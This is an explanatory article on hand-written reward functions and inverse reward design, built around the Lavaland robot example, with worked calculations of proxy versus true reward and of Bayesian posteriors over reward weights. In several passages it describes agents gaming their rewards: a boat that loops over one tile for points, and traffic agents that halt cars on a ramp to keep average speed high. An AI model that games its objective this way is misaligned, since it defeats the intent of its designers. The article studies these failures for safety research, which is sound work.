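# Hand-designed reward functions, unseen hazards and reward uncertainty

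## Rewards, features and the lava example

A reward function assigns a number to each situation an artificial agent can get into, and the agent acts to maximize the sum of those numbers. Engineers who build robots and driving systems often write this function by hand. They pick some measurable properties of the world, give each a weight, watch what the agent does in a simulator or on a test track, and adjust the weights until the behaviour looks right. This process corrects only the mistakes that appear in testing, so a hazard that never occurs there can go without a penalty, and an agent that meets it later has no reason to avoid it.

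One response is for the agent to treat the written reward as evidence about what the designer wanted, rather than as final. The agent keeps a probability distribution over the rewards the designer might have meant and acts cautiously where those rewards differ. Researchers call this reward uncertainty. Much of the early work on it uses toy maps in which lava represents a hazard the designer didn't anticipate.

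### Grid worlds and Markov decision processes

The toy maps are grid worlds. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) uses a version that resembles a small chess board. The agent occupies one cell and at each step moves left, right, up or down, unless a wall blocks the way.

Such a map is a simple case of a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of an agent acting step by step. It has a set of states (here, the agent's cell and anything else on the map that can change) and a set of actions (the four moves). A transition rule gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and action. A reward function assigns a number to states, or to actions taken in them. The number of steps is often limited. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state, and a trajectory is the sequence of states and actions produced by following a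 policy once, which on a map is a route. The optimal policy is the one with the highest expected sum of rewards.

Leike and colleagues give +50 for entering the goal cell and −1 for every step. Reaching the goal in eight moves earns 42 and reaching it in twelve earns 38, so the agent has an incentive to take fewer steps. Somebody has to choose the +50 and the −1, because the definition doesn't determine them.

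### Features and weights

Few designers write a separate number for every cell. They choose features, meaning measured properties of a state or route, and multiply each by a weight. If φ(ξ) is the list of feature values for a trajectory ξ and w the list of weights, the linear reward is

r(ξ; w) = w · φ(ξ),

that is, each feature times its weight, all added up. Take two features, the number of steps and the number of grass cells crossed, with weights −1 and −2 (the numbers are illustrative). Two routes lead to the same target:

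- Route A, 6 steps, 3 of them on grass: (−1 × 6) + (−2 × 3) = −12
- Route B, 9 steps, none on grass: (−1 × 9) + (−2 × 0) = −9

The agent takes route B. It would do the same with any grass weight below −1, so a designer who watches it go round the lawn learns little about the weight she chose except that it is negative enough.

Sorg, Singh and Lewis point out in *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent* that the linear form can represent any reward if there is a yes-or-no feature for every situation the agent can tell apart. The short list of features the designer picks restricts a hand-written reward more than the linear form does.

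Engineers routinely write such lists today. The walking-robot reward in *HORIZON* (2026) has fourteen terms, including +1.25 for tracking the commanded speed and −5.0 on the squared error in body height, and *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) has a fixed −10 for each joint outside its limits. For simulated cars, *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) adds up nine terms, including ones for collisions, leaving the road and comfort. Some driving rewards are not plain sums. *Beyond Policy Support* (2026) multiplies progress along the route by factors such as speed and lane position, then subtracts penalties. Two ablations suggest that the choice of terms matters. In *Driving is a Game* (2025), changing the weights barely affected a planner's benchmark performance, but deleting whole terms hurt it noticeably. In *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with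 Trajectory Scorer* (2025), a planner trained on safety terms alone avoided collisions well but made poor progress. The benchmark exposed the omission, so the researchers were able to fix it by adding a progress term. In *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026) automate the work by having language models draft the features for tasks such as insulin dosing and highway driving, then learning the weights from preferences, but the result is still a linear reward over a small set of features fixed beforehand.

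### What the designer wants and what she writes

The true reward is the function that would express what the designer wants in every environment, and the proxy reward is the function she writes down. Designers use a proxy because nobody has the true reward in written form in real applications. In experiments, researchers write a true reward themselves, hide it from the agent and use it to evaluate the agent's behavior.

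The designer writes her proxy and checks it in a training environment. After she has finished checking, the agent acts in a test environment, which may contain things the training environment lacked. A proxy that is excellent in training can therefore be terrible in the test environment, even though the proxy itself hasn't changed. An agent that maximises the proxy exactly as written in every environment is called a literal agent.

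*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the standard illustration. Alice, an engineer, wants a mobile robot called Rob to drive to a target. She expects it to encounter grass lawns and dirt paths, so she trains a perception system to recognise those kinds of terrain. She then uses the system's output to define a reward for reaching the target quickly while avoiding grass where possible. Rob behaves well at first, but after Alice deploys it, it encounters lava. The perception system has never received such an input and returns a meaningless classification, from which the reward function computes an arbitrary value. If that value makes the lava look like a good short cut, Rob drives into it.

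However carefully Alice had checked her reward on her own maps, she would not have found the problem, because where there is no lava, a reward that penalises lava produces the same driving as one that ignores it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues base their remedy on this fact. A robot that knows where Alice tested it can infer that she might equally have meant the lava-avoiding reward. They call this inference inverse reward design.

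The experimental version of the story, a grid world named Lavaland, has an easier and a harder form. In the easier form, the robot has a feature for lava, but the feature's weight has no effect on anything Alice can observe in training. In the harder form, the robot has no lava feature, only raw sensor readings whose pattern varies by terrain. These are rather different problems, because in the easier form the robot can at least recognise lava, even though the weight on it is untested.

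### Where the problem got its names

*Where Do Rewards Come From?* (Singh, Lewis and Barto, 2009) predates Alice's example and used simulated animals to study which reward a designer should write. In one experiment, an animal gained a point of fitness for each step it was not hungry. Drinking earned no points, but a thirsty animal could not eat. The researchers searched 3,240 reward functions for the one that led a learning animal to the highest fitness. Every reward that beat the best one based on fitness alone included a penalty for thirst. A reward that differs from the real objective can therefore serve that objective better, because it gives a limited learner guidance it needs.

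Hadfield-Menell and colleagues take the formal set-up from this line of work, under the name "reward design problem", but move the limitation to the designer. In their version, her reward differs from the objective because she made a mistake.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) gave the mistake its usual name, a negative side effect. Its example is a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase in its path. A designer can add a penalty for the vase, but the robot could break many other things in the room, and an objective that mentions only the box gives no weight to any of them. An agent may then do serious damage for a tiny gain on its task. One remedy the paper sketches is an agent that is uncertain about its reward, with a prior that random changes to the world are more likely to be bad than good. *Avoiding Negative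 Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, by Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar, gives a more everyday example of a self-driving car that optimises travel time, so it does not slow down for puddles and drenches people on the pavement.

### Three failures that are easy to confuse

Rob's accident is a side effect. The robot does harm while pursuing the task Alice set, because her reward omits a proper penalty for that harm.

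In reward hacking, by contrast, the agent collects the reward without doing the task. Leike and colleagues built a boat race in which the agent earns 3 points whenever it enters an arrow tile in the clockwise direction. The agent is supposed to go round the track, but it can earn just as much by stepping back and forth over one tile, and both of the learning algorithms they tried ended up doing that instead of finishing the race. Hacking is not always clearly distinct from side effects. In one variant of Lavaland, lava looks like the target to one of the robot's two sensors, so an agent that takes its reward function literally may seek the lava out, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues count that as hacking. Usage in the field is even looser. For example, the forum post *Reward Function Design* uses "reward hacking", "specification gaming" and "outer misalignment" interchangeably for rewards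 that favour behaviour contrary to the programmer's intention.

An agent can also go wrong when its reward is correct. Suppose the target is in the top right corner of every training map. An agent rewarded for reaching the target may learn to head for that corner, and keep doing so after the target moves. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. An agent with a correct objective can also fail because it lacks relevant information. Saisubramanian and colleagues describe self-driving cars in Boston that stopped for seagulls in the road. Users wanted the cars to avoid hitting obstacles, but the cars' software lacked the information that edging forward could scare the birds away.

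One can tell these cases apart by computing the value of the bad behaviour under the reward as written. Rob's drive through the lava scores well, and so does the dithering boat. The agent that heads for the empty corner scores badly, and more varied training could teach it better. More training would not fix the first two, because, as Amodei and colleagues note, a wrong objective leads to harm even with perfect learning and unlimited data. Leike and colleagues add that an agent that copes better with a changed environment generally earns more reward, whereas a faulty reward gives the agent no incentive to correct the fault. Reward uncertainty is meant to address faults in the reward, so there is little reason to expect it to help an agent that has learned to pursue the wrong goal under a good reward.

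### Two grid worlds with lava

Lava appears in both of the 2017 papers, and readers often confuse the two tasks. In Lavaland, the proxy reward is designed for a training map that is 70% dirt and 30% grass, apart from the targets. Lava appears only in the test map, where it covers about 5% of the cells.

In the lava world of Leike and colleagues, lava is present from the start of training. The agent must cross a lava lake by a bridge, which is shifted by one cell, up or down, in the test environment. The reward is correct throughout, so the task tests whether a trained policy still works after a small change in layout, an example of distributional shift. Both algorithms they tested failed. After a million training steps, Rainbow averaged a return of −72.5 on the shifted map and A2C averaged −78.5, whereas any agent that reached the goal within 49 steps would have finished above zero. In some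 runs the agent headed straight for the lava, and in others it bumped into the same wall for the whole episode.

A planner that computed a new route from the shifted map and its old reward would cross the bridge safely. In Lavaland the same planner could go straight into the lava, because the old reward is at fault. Leike and colleagues suggest sensing the lava and steering round it, or learning a route in training that keeps well clear of it. Both remedies work only if the agent already has reason to treat lava as bad, which it never acquired on Alice's maps.

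## Writing a reward from chosen features, and how a hazard gets past it

Alice designed her reward by trial and error. If the robot cut across a lawn on a test map, she raised the penalty for grass, and if it took an absurdly long way round, she lowered the penalty again. She stopped when the routes looked right. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 expert practitioners of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that trains agents by reward, and found that 92% had arrived at their most recent reward function by trial and error. They also cite a review of reinforcement learning for autonomous driving in which every publication surveyed reported using trial and error.

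### What a good test run establishes

No route on Alice's training maps crosses lava, so the lava weight is always multiplied by zero and doesn't affect any route's total. A training environment gives information about a feature's weight only if the feature differs between the available routes. Even then, it usually just narrows the weight to a range, as with the grass penalty, which could be anything below −1.

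The same gap appears in more elaborate methods. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) assumes that the proxy correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that some reference policy visits, then considers the worst true reward consistent with that correlation. The correlation places no constraint on states and actions the reference policy never reaches, so the true reward there could be arbitrarily low. Even a proxy that correlated perfectly with Alice's wishes on all her maps could be wrong about lava. The paper's guarantee of improvement over the reference policy therefore covers only policies that stay within the states and actions the reference policy visits.

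### The lava map

For example, suppose a small map has two routes to the target. In the proxy reward, the target is worth +10, each dirt cell −1 and each lava cell 0. The true reward is the same except that each lava cell is worth −10.

| Route | Cells | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short route | 4 dirt, 2 lava, target | 10 − 4 + 0 = 6 | 10 − 4 − 20 = −14 |
| Detour | 8 dirt, target | 10 − 8 = 2 | 10 − 8 = 2 |

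The literal agent compares 6 with 2 and drives through the lava. Its regret is the true reward of the best available behaviour minus the true reward of its own behaviour, which is 2 − (−14) = 16.

If dirt replaces the lava, the map becomes one Alice might have trained on. Under both the proxy and the true reward, the short route is worth 10 − 6 = 4 and the detour is worth 2. The robot correctly takes the short route, so nothing on this map would prompt Alice to revise the proxy.

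Any lava weight below −2 would have kept the robot out of the lava, so she did not need to find the exact penalty. With a lava weight of w, the short route is worth 6 + 2w, which is less than the detour's 2 when w is below −2. The training map is equally consistent with all of these weights, with zero, and with a positive weight.

Giving lava a penalty of zero makes the robot prefer it to dirt, which has a penalty of 1 per cell, rather than leaving it indifferent. The robot would choose lava even between two routes of equal length. A designer who penalizes only the terrain she knows gives every other kind of terrain the lowest penalty on the map. A penalty of 1 for every step, regardless of terrain, removes that preference, but the robot would still take the short route because its total penalty is 2, compared with 4 for the long one.

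### Three ways a hazard gets in

On this map the robot can count lava cells, but the weight on that count is wrong because no test ever depended on it. This can happen even to a careful designer, because a perception system can easily distinguish more kinds of terrain than the designer has thought about, and each kind needs a weight. In the easier version of Lavaland, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues drew the proxy reward at random, so the robot might start with almost any weight on lava.

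The robot may also have no lava feature, as in the harder version of Lavaland, where each cell produces 50 noisy readings. Alice has in mind +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. To get these values from the readings, she could train a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target, then assign the cell that label's value. The classifier has no label for lava, so it labels every lava cell as one of the other three.

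Suppose the classifier reads each lava cell as target with probability 1/3, independently of the others. (The figure is illustrative. It is what guessing evenly among three labels would give.) With five lava cells on the map, the chance that at least one looks like a target is

1 − (2/3)⁵ = 211/243 ≈ 87%.

One misread lava cell is enough to do damage, because the planner searches the whole map for valuable cells and will find the false target if it is close. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say this is why the literal robot did worse with a classifier than without one. The 87% figure assumes that the errors are independent. If all lava looks alike to the classifier, it will misread every cell or none, and the chance of a misreading drops back to 1/3, but when one happens the entire lava field looks like a target.

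Alice can instead skip the labels and fit a linear function from the raw readings to values, using 1,000 samples of the terrain she knows. This avoids forcing lava into a familiar category. But the function was fitted only to readings from dirt, grass and targets, so its value for lava is an extrapolation, and there is no particular reason for that value to be negative.

A hazard can also get in through two features that agree throughout training and come apart afterwards. In the two-sensor variant of Lavaland, both sensors are accurate on the training map, but lava later looks like grass to one (sensor A) and like the target to the other (sensor B). Suppose the reward takes a share s of each cell's value from B and the rest from A, with the target at +10, dirt at −1 and grass at −2. As long as the sensors agree, s makes no difference. A lava cell, however, is worth −2(1 − s) + 10s = 12s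 − 2, and the short route comes to

10 − 4 + 2(12s − 2) = 2 + 24s.

The detour is still worth 2, so any reliance on sensor B sends the robot through the lava. Relying on A alone only makes the lava route tie with the detour. Alice had no evidence for choosing one share over another, and she probably didn't know she was choosing.

### Where lava fits among reward errors

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, sort faulty proxies into three kinds and illustrate them with traffic. A misweighted proxy contains the right quantities in the wrong proportions, such as commute time and acceleration with too small a penalty on acceleration. A proxy with an ontological error captures a concept through a different quantity, such as average speed instead of commute time. A proxy with a scope error measures the right thing over too small an area. For example, a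 city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

Lava can fall under more than one of these categories, depending on the setup. On the small map, the fault is a misweighting, because the proxy and the true reward have the same features and differ in a single weight. Where the robot has no lava feature, the fault is ontological, at least as Pan and colleagues use the label, since they apply it to a pandemic-policy reward that ignores political cost altogether. The two-sensor case also looks ontological, because the reward uses "sensor B reports a target" in place of "this is the target". Calling the fault a scope error would misuse the term, even though Alice tested only on a restricted set of maps. In a scope error, the restriction is on what the reward measures, and Alice's reward evaluates every cell the robot enters.

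The taxonomy describes how two reward functions differ but doesn't cover whether a designer could have noticed the difference. Pan and colleagues built nine faulty proxies across four simulated tasks (traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and an Atari game), trained agents on them and measured the true reward. In five of the nine, the true reward fell as the agents became more capable. This happened with one of the four misweightings, three of the four ontological errors and the single scope error, though nine cases are too few to estimate a rate for each kind. Anyone able to measure the true reward in the training environment could have detected all nine faults there, whereas Alice could measure it perfectly on her own maps and find nothing wrong.

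Their results give another reason to distrust a good test run. In one traffic task, the proxy reward is the average speed of all cars, while the true objective is a short average commute. Agents with small neural networks learned to merge onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the ramp so that the many cars already on the highway never had to slow down. This kept the average speed high but left the passengers on the ramp stuck. A designer who approved the reward after watching a small network would have been wrong about the large one, even though the reward and the road were the same.

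### How experts write rewards

Booth and colleagues observed 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, as they designed a reward in a one-hour session. The task was a version of one from Singh and colleagues, in which a hungry animal can't eat while thirsty. Food is in one corner of a small grid and water in another, each run lasts 200 steps, and at each step the animal has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The reward consisted of just four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not, and it was supposed to work wherever the food and water were. Participants also chose a learning algorithm and its settings.

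With food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 participants (83%) submitted a reward whose optimal policy did the task properly. With food and water in opposite corners, 14 did (47%). One participant gave 1.0 when the animal was neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.5 when it was only hungry or only thirsty, and −0.05 when it was both. When the food is three steps from the water, the animal has about a 73% chance of reaching it before getting thirsty, and the trip is worth making. At nine steps the chance is about 39%, and the best policy under this reward is to stay by the water and collect 0.5 a step without ever eating.

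The software chose new positions for food and water each time a participant trained an agent. A third of the possible layouts have them in opposite corners, so a participant who trained only the required minimum of three agents had roughly a 30% chance of never seeing such a layout. This resembles Alice's situation but is much milder, because the participants knew that other layouts existed and had every relevant feature in front of them. More than half still failed, which suggests that careful people will miss things in harder settings. But the 47% comes from one toy task under time pressure, so it is not an estimate of how often designers overlook a hazard.

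The sessions also suggest some reasons why the rewards went wrong. Most participants (83%) ranked the four situations by how good each one seemed and assigned numbers to match. Fewer than a third remarked that the agent adds up rewards over time, which makes a modest reward for standing by the water so attractive. Nearly everyone (97%) added extra hints for the agent, even though any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain objective alone.

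Participants tried about four reward functions each, but revising did not reliably produce a better one. Of the 22 who tried more than one and submitted a reward that worked in the easy layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded an earlier attempt that did much better with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues call this overfitting a reward to an algorithm. They found the same problem on a larger scale when they trained agents on 5,196 reward functions and ranked the results. When they changed only the discount factor, which sets how much the agent values later rewards, from 0.99 to 0.8, the new ranking was almost unrelated to the old one, with a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical. So when behaviour looks right, the designer has learned only how her reward performs with one environment and one learner.

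### More features and more test maps

Alice could add a lava feature and test the robot on a map with lava. She would see it drive into the lava and could fix the weight in a minute. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) are otherwise pessimistic about fixed rewards, but in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* they agree that a designer can typically patch any particular failure once she has identified it. They argue, however, that there are too many possible failures to list beforehand.

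Suppose a hazard appears on one map in 100 and Alice tests on 100 maps drawn at random. She has a 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of never seeing it. If there are ten such hazards, independent of one another, she has about a 1% chance of seeing them all. With 1,000 maps she would almost certainly see all ten, so more testing works for hazards this common. But she would still miss a hazard that appears on one map in 10,000 about 90% of the time. These figures also assume that she draws her maps from the places where the robot will eventually drive, since maps of a region without volcanoes won't contain lava, however many she tests.

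Each extra feature also adds a weight that needs testing. If Alice adds a lava feature but has no map with lava in it, she can't test the feature's weight, as on the small map above. If she has such a map but no lava feature, she can at least see the accident, but she may find that no adjustment to the weights on dirt, grass and target prevents it without spoiling the robot's behaviour elsewhere. She needs both the feature and the map, so somebody has to have thought of lava.

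A recent method from Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asks people for preferences between imagined trajectories, which are lists of feature totals that no agent has to produce. In a pandemic, for example, the choice might be between few critical cases under a long strict lockdown and more cases under looser rules. The totals come from guessed ranges rather than a simulator, so a feature can vary in these comparisons even if it never varies in any available environment. If lava is one of the features, someone can say how many extra dirt cells they would cross to avoid it, which tests the weight on lava.

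However, the method depends on the list, which comes from a conversation between two language models about the task and what the agent can observe. Even when Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues gave a language model a very detailed account of the true reward for an insulin-dosing task and had it write the reward directly, the resulting ranking of trajectories had a correlation of only 0.21 with the true ranking. Building features first and then having a model state preferences, based on the same account, raised the correlation to 0.84. For one of the traffic rewards, it rose only from 0.17 to 0.20. No human stated any preferences in these experiments. The trajectories used for scoring came from the ordinary simulators with no hazard held back, so the results don't show how often the conversation would identify something like lava.

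### What theory adds about incomplete rewards

If some omissions are unavoidable, it matters how much harm they do. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this with a world described by L attributes, where a human wants more of each. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The robot maximizes a proxy that includes only J of the attributes, where J is smaller than L.

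Their first theorem is that if the world settles into a final state, every unmentioned attribute ends up at its minimum. This is because if one were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it a little and use the freed resources on a mentioned attribute to increase its proxy, so the world would not have settled yet.

The floor might be comfortable, so ending there need not be a disaster. The second theorem gives the conditions under which it is. For every level of utility u, however low, the feasible states that are at least as good as u must form a compact set. This means roughly that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. Under this condition, for any u, any incomplete proxy and any attribute the proxy omits, the robot eventually drives the human's utility down to u or below if the floor for that attribute is low enough. The converse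 also holds: where compactness fails, there is an incomplete proxy that the robot can maximise while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level. Diminishing returns on every attribute, together with some technical conditions, guarantee compactness.

Their example is a recommender system whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The proxy covers only two of the four. Overall utility rises at first and then drops below where it started, whichever two the designers pick. A designer who stops observing during the early rise will therefore see only improvement, even though the reward is incomplete.

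The small lava map satisfies only part of this. The reward omits lava, and the robot crosses it to save steps. The floor matters as the theorem suggests, since two lava cells at −10 each make the shortcut much worse than the other route, while at −1 each it would have been the right choice. But the loss stops at 16, because the map has two routes and the robot drives once. Losses can grow arbitrarily large only if the robot can keep reducing an omitted attribute, and a designer can't assume that every omitted attribute allows this.

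Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. In the first, the robot holds every unmentioned attribute at its current value. With a suitable proxy, any gain in proxy reward is then a gain in utility, but it is hard to hold constant a large set of things that nobody has listed. In the second, the human keeps replacing the proxy as the world changes, always mentioning the attributes she currently cares about most. This guarantees improvement if the robot moves slowly enough and wastes nothing, but the human must also be able to tell which attributes matter at each moment. Alice would have to notice the lava before the robot reached it.

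Marklund and colleagues approach the question by counting information. They consider a fixed reward that depends only on outcomes, and an agent that knows its environment and optimises this reward fully. They call the result catastrophic if it falls below a threshold set between two baselines: the value of the best policy chosen in ignorance of both the environment and the designer's wishes, and the much lower value of competently pursuing an arbitrary goal. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

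(1 / p) × D(V ‖ ε).

Here p is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome it aimed for. V is the safety threshold, and ε is a small number reflecting how well an arbitrary goal tends to turn out. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probabilities are, which grows as ε shrinks. The factor 1/p is there because the agent may be unable to reach a given safe outcome, so the designer needs a long list of alternatives.

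The size of the bound depends heavily on the numbers used. With V = 0.5, ε = 0.001 and p = one in a million (again illustrative), D is about 4 bits and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which would be no obstacle. Marklund and colleagues get a prohibitive figure for an agent that maintains a company's software. They roughly estimate that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

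The main theorem also assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. This is a severe assumption, because it means that a designer who explains that one lava field is bad has explained nothing about the next. The paper relaxes it by grouping outcomes into clusters that share a reward, and argues that in a deterministic world the factor 1/p may stay just as large, because similar outcomes tend to be reachable in the same circumstances. But the clusters are still independent of each other, and the paper leaves more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

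Alice would need few bits to account for lava, since she would only have to convey that a lava cell carries a penalty greater than 2. She didn't do so because nothing prompted her to. The bound matters more for the full range of things she might have left out, and for agents capable enough to find them.

More encouragingly, Marklund and colleagues prove that, under a mild condition, there is always a proxy and a limit on the agent's optimisation that together do better than the best uninformed policy, however few bits the designer can supply. In practice, developers often impose such a limit by keeping the trained policy close to an earlier one. A robot restricted to the kinds of driving it did on Alice's maps would stay off the lava, but it would also stay off any harmless surface missing from her maps.

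## Inferring which rewards the designer could have meant

Inverse reward design (IRD) requires a theory of what Alice wanted, unlike simply keeping the robot to the kinds of driving it did on her maps. The robot assumes that Alice kept her proxy because it produced good driving on those maps, then works out which true rewards would have made that driving good. If very different rewards would all have made it good, the robot has reason to be uncertain about which one she meant.

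### The designer's choice as a probability

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that a designer is more likely to choose a proxy if it leads to behaviour with higher true reward in the training environment. To use this assumption, the robot needs the chosen proxy, a description of the training environment, the set of proxies the designer could have written and the set of true rewards she could have had in mind. It also needs an agent model, which gives the probability of each trajectory when an agent optimises a given proxy. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) notes that the two sets of rewards need not be the same. Alice might write rewards only for dirt, grass and targets, while the robot considers true rewards that also have a weight on lava.

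Let w̃ be the proxy's weights and w the weights of one candidate for the true reward. The robot works out how it would drive under w̃ in the training environment M̃ and computes the expected feature totals of that driving, φ̃. If the proxy always leads to the same route, φ̃ is simply that route's cell counts. Under the candidate w, the driving is worth w · φ̃, and the probability that the designer would have chosen this proxy is

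P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w · φ̃).

The number β measures how good the robot believes the designer is at choosing rewards. At β = 0, she picks at random, so the robot learns nothing from her choice. At β = 1, she is about 2.7 times as likely to pick one proxy as another if it leads to behaviour worth one point more. At very high β, she almost always picks a proxy that leads to the best achievable behaviour.

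Bayes' rule turns this around to give the posterior, the probability of each candidate given the proxy:

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w · φ̃) / Z̃(w).

P(w) is the prior, the probability the robot gave to w before it saw the proxy. The normalising constant, Z̃(w), is the sum of exp(β w · φ) over every proxy the designer could have written, where φ stands for the feature totals each proxy would have produced.

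The formula depends on the proxy's weights only through φ̃, so two proxies that lead to exactly the same driving in training give the same posterior, even if one has a weight of 0 on lava and the other has a weight of −100.

### A worked inference about grass

Suppose a training map has two routes to the target. Route A crosses 6 dirt cells, and route B crosses 1 dirt cell and 3 grass cells. Alice's proxy sends the robot along route A. The robot already knows that dirt is worth −1 per cell, and it considers grass weights of −1, −2 and −5 equally likely. Let β be 1, and let the normalising constant cover just the two possible behaviours, taking A and taking B. (All these numbers are illustrative.)

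| Grass weight | Value of A | Value of B | Probability of choosing A | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −6 | −1 − 3 = −4 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| −2 | −6 | −1 − 6 = −7 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| −5 | −6 | −1 − 15 = −16 | 1.00 | 0.54 |

For a grass weight of −1, the probability of choosing A is e⁻⁶ / (e⁻⁶ + e⁻⁴), or about 0.12. The three probabilities add up to 1.85, and dividing each by that total gives the posterior.

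If grass were worth −1, route B would have been better by 2 points, so Alice would have been mistaken to accept a proxy that leads to A. The robot assigns this a low but nonzero probability. Weights of −2 and −5 both make A the better route, so her choice gives little evidence for one over the other. With β = 5, the posterior on −1 falls almost to zero, and −2 and −5 get about 0.5 each.

Route A contains no grass, so exp(β w · φ̃) is e⁻⁶ for all three candidates. The whole change from the prior therefore comes from the normalising constant, which reflects what Alice could have had instead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to how people interpret language. A listener who hears "some of the apples are red" concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so. Similarly, if Alice didn't mind grass, she could have written a reward that sent the robot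 over the lawn.

A second map can limit the grass weight in the other direction. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate proxy for each training environment, and the robot treats these proxies as independent evidence about one true reward, so it can multiply their likelihoods. Suppose Alice's second map offers a choice between 12 dirt cells and the same 1 dirt and 3 grass, and her proxy for this map sends the robot over the grass. With a grass weight of −5, that route scores 4 points lower than the dirt route. Combining both maps gives probabilities of about 0.14, 0.84 and 0.02 for weights of −1, −2 and −5. The independence assumption fails if Alice makes the second proxy by editing the first, since she may copy a mistake that the robot will then count twice.

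### The weight on lava stays at its prior

Neither map contains lava, so the likelihood doesn't depend on the lava weight. If the prior treats the lava weight as independent of the other weights, its posterior is exactly its prior, even though the robot has learned something about grass.

In particular, it doesn't treat the 0 in Alice's proxy as evidence that lava is harmless. Hadfield-Menell explained on the podcast AXRP that the reward value given to lava could not have changed the robot's behaviour in the development environment, so he wouldn't expect the designer to have thought very hard about it.

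Suppose the robot's prior for the lava weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. On the small lava map, the short route is the wrong choice if the weight is below −2. The robot assigns this a probability of about 34% both before and after seeing Alice's proxy.

The same thing happens to the robot whose two sensors agreed throughout training. The posterior on the share s that comes from sensor B equals its prior, even though the proxy sets s to a definite value.

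If the prior links the grass and lava weights, the posterior on the lava weight can change without any lava in training. For example, a robot that assumed lava was always twice as bad as grass would conclude from the first map that the lava weight is −2, −4 or −10 with probabilities 0.06, 0.40 and 0.54. This conclusion would depend entirely on the assumed link.

### Approximating the normalising constant

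With two routes, computing the normalising constant takes one addition. In general, the robot has to consider every proxy the designer could have written and solve a planning problem for each one to find out how it would have driven under that proxy. Ten features with ten possible weights each give ten billion proxies, and continuous weights give infinitely many, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use two approximations.

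In the first, the robot draws a finite sample of proxies, plans once for each and stores the feature totals φᵢ. It can then reuse these for every candidate w. It also plans for w itself, obtaining feature totals φ_w, and includes them in the sum:

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w · φ_w) + Σᵢ exp(β w · φᵢ).

Each new candidate therefore requires solving one more planning problem. The 2017 paper prints the first term as w · φ_w, without β or the exponential. This must be a misprint, because on the grass map a grass weight of −2 would make the first term −6, while the exponentials are all close to zero, so the normalising constant would be negative. Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), prints the exponential.

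The researchers found by experiment that including the candidate's own behaviour in the sum helped. Hadfield-Menell suggests that this is because the largest term in a sum of exponentials often approximates the whole sum reasonably well, and φ_w is by definition the best behaviour under w. On the grass map, suppose the robot samples two proxies and both happen to take route A. Without the extra term, the sum includes only route A, and the posteriors of all three grass weights stay at 1/3. With the term, the candidate −1 adds route B to its sum, and its posterior falls to 0.14.

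The second approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum (in general, an integral) over trajectories:

Z(w) = (∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ)^β.

This turns the problem into maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward from demonstrations of behaviour, and the maximum-entropy version assumes that a demonstrator takes each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of the trajectory's reward. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, then infers the reward as if it had seen β demonstrations with feature totals φ̃. The more it trusts Alice as a designer, the larger β is. The table above shows this method with one demonstration of route A.

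The designer never has to give these demonstrations herself, which can be a considerable advantage. As Hadfield-Menell points out, no human can directly control the motors of a seven-joint robot arm, but a person can write a reward and leave the planning to the robot.

The result depends a lot on the agent model. The table assumes that the agent always takes the best route under the proxy. In Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' formal model, the designer instead expects a slightly noisy agent, which takes each trajectory with probability proportional to the exponential of its proxy reward. If Alice's proxy has a grass weight of −2, such an agent takes route A 73% of the time and route B 27% of the time. Its expected totals are 4.66 dirt cells and 0.81 grass cells. The posterior probabilities of grass weights −1, −2 and −5 are then about 0.25, 0.67 and 0.08, compared with 0.06, 0.40 and 0.54 in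 the table. The weight −5 goes from most likely to least likely because an agent with that weight would hardly ever step on grass.

With this agent model, the robot infers that the intended grass weight is fairly close to the proxy's, because the noisy agent's behaviour depends on the exact size of that weight. The lava weight stays at its prior under either model, because the training environment has no lava for the agent to reach, even by chance.

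### Changes that cancel out

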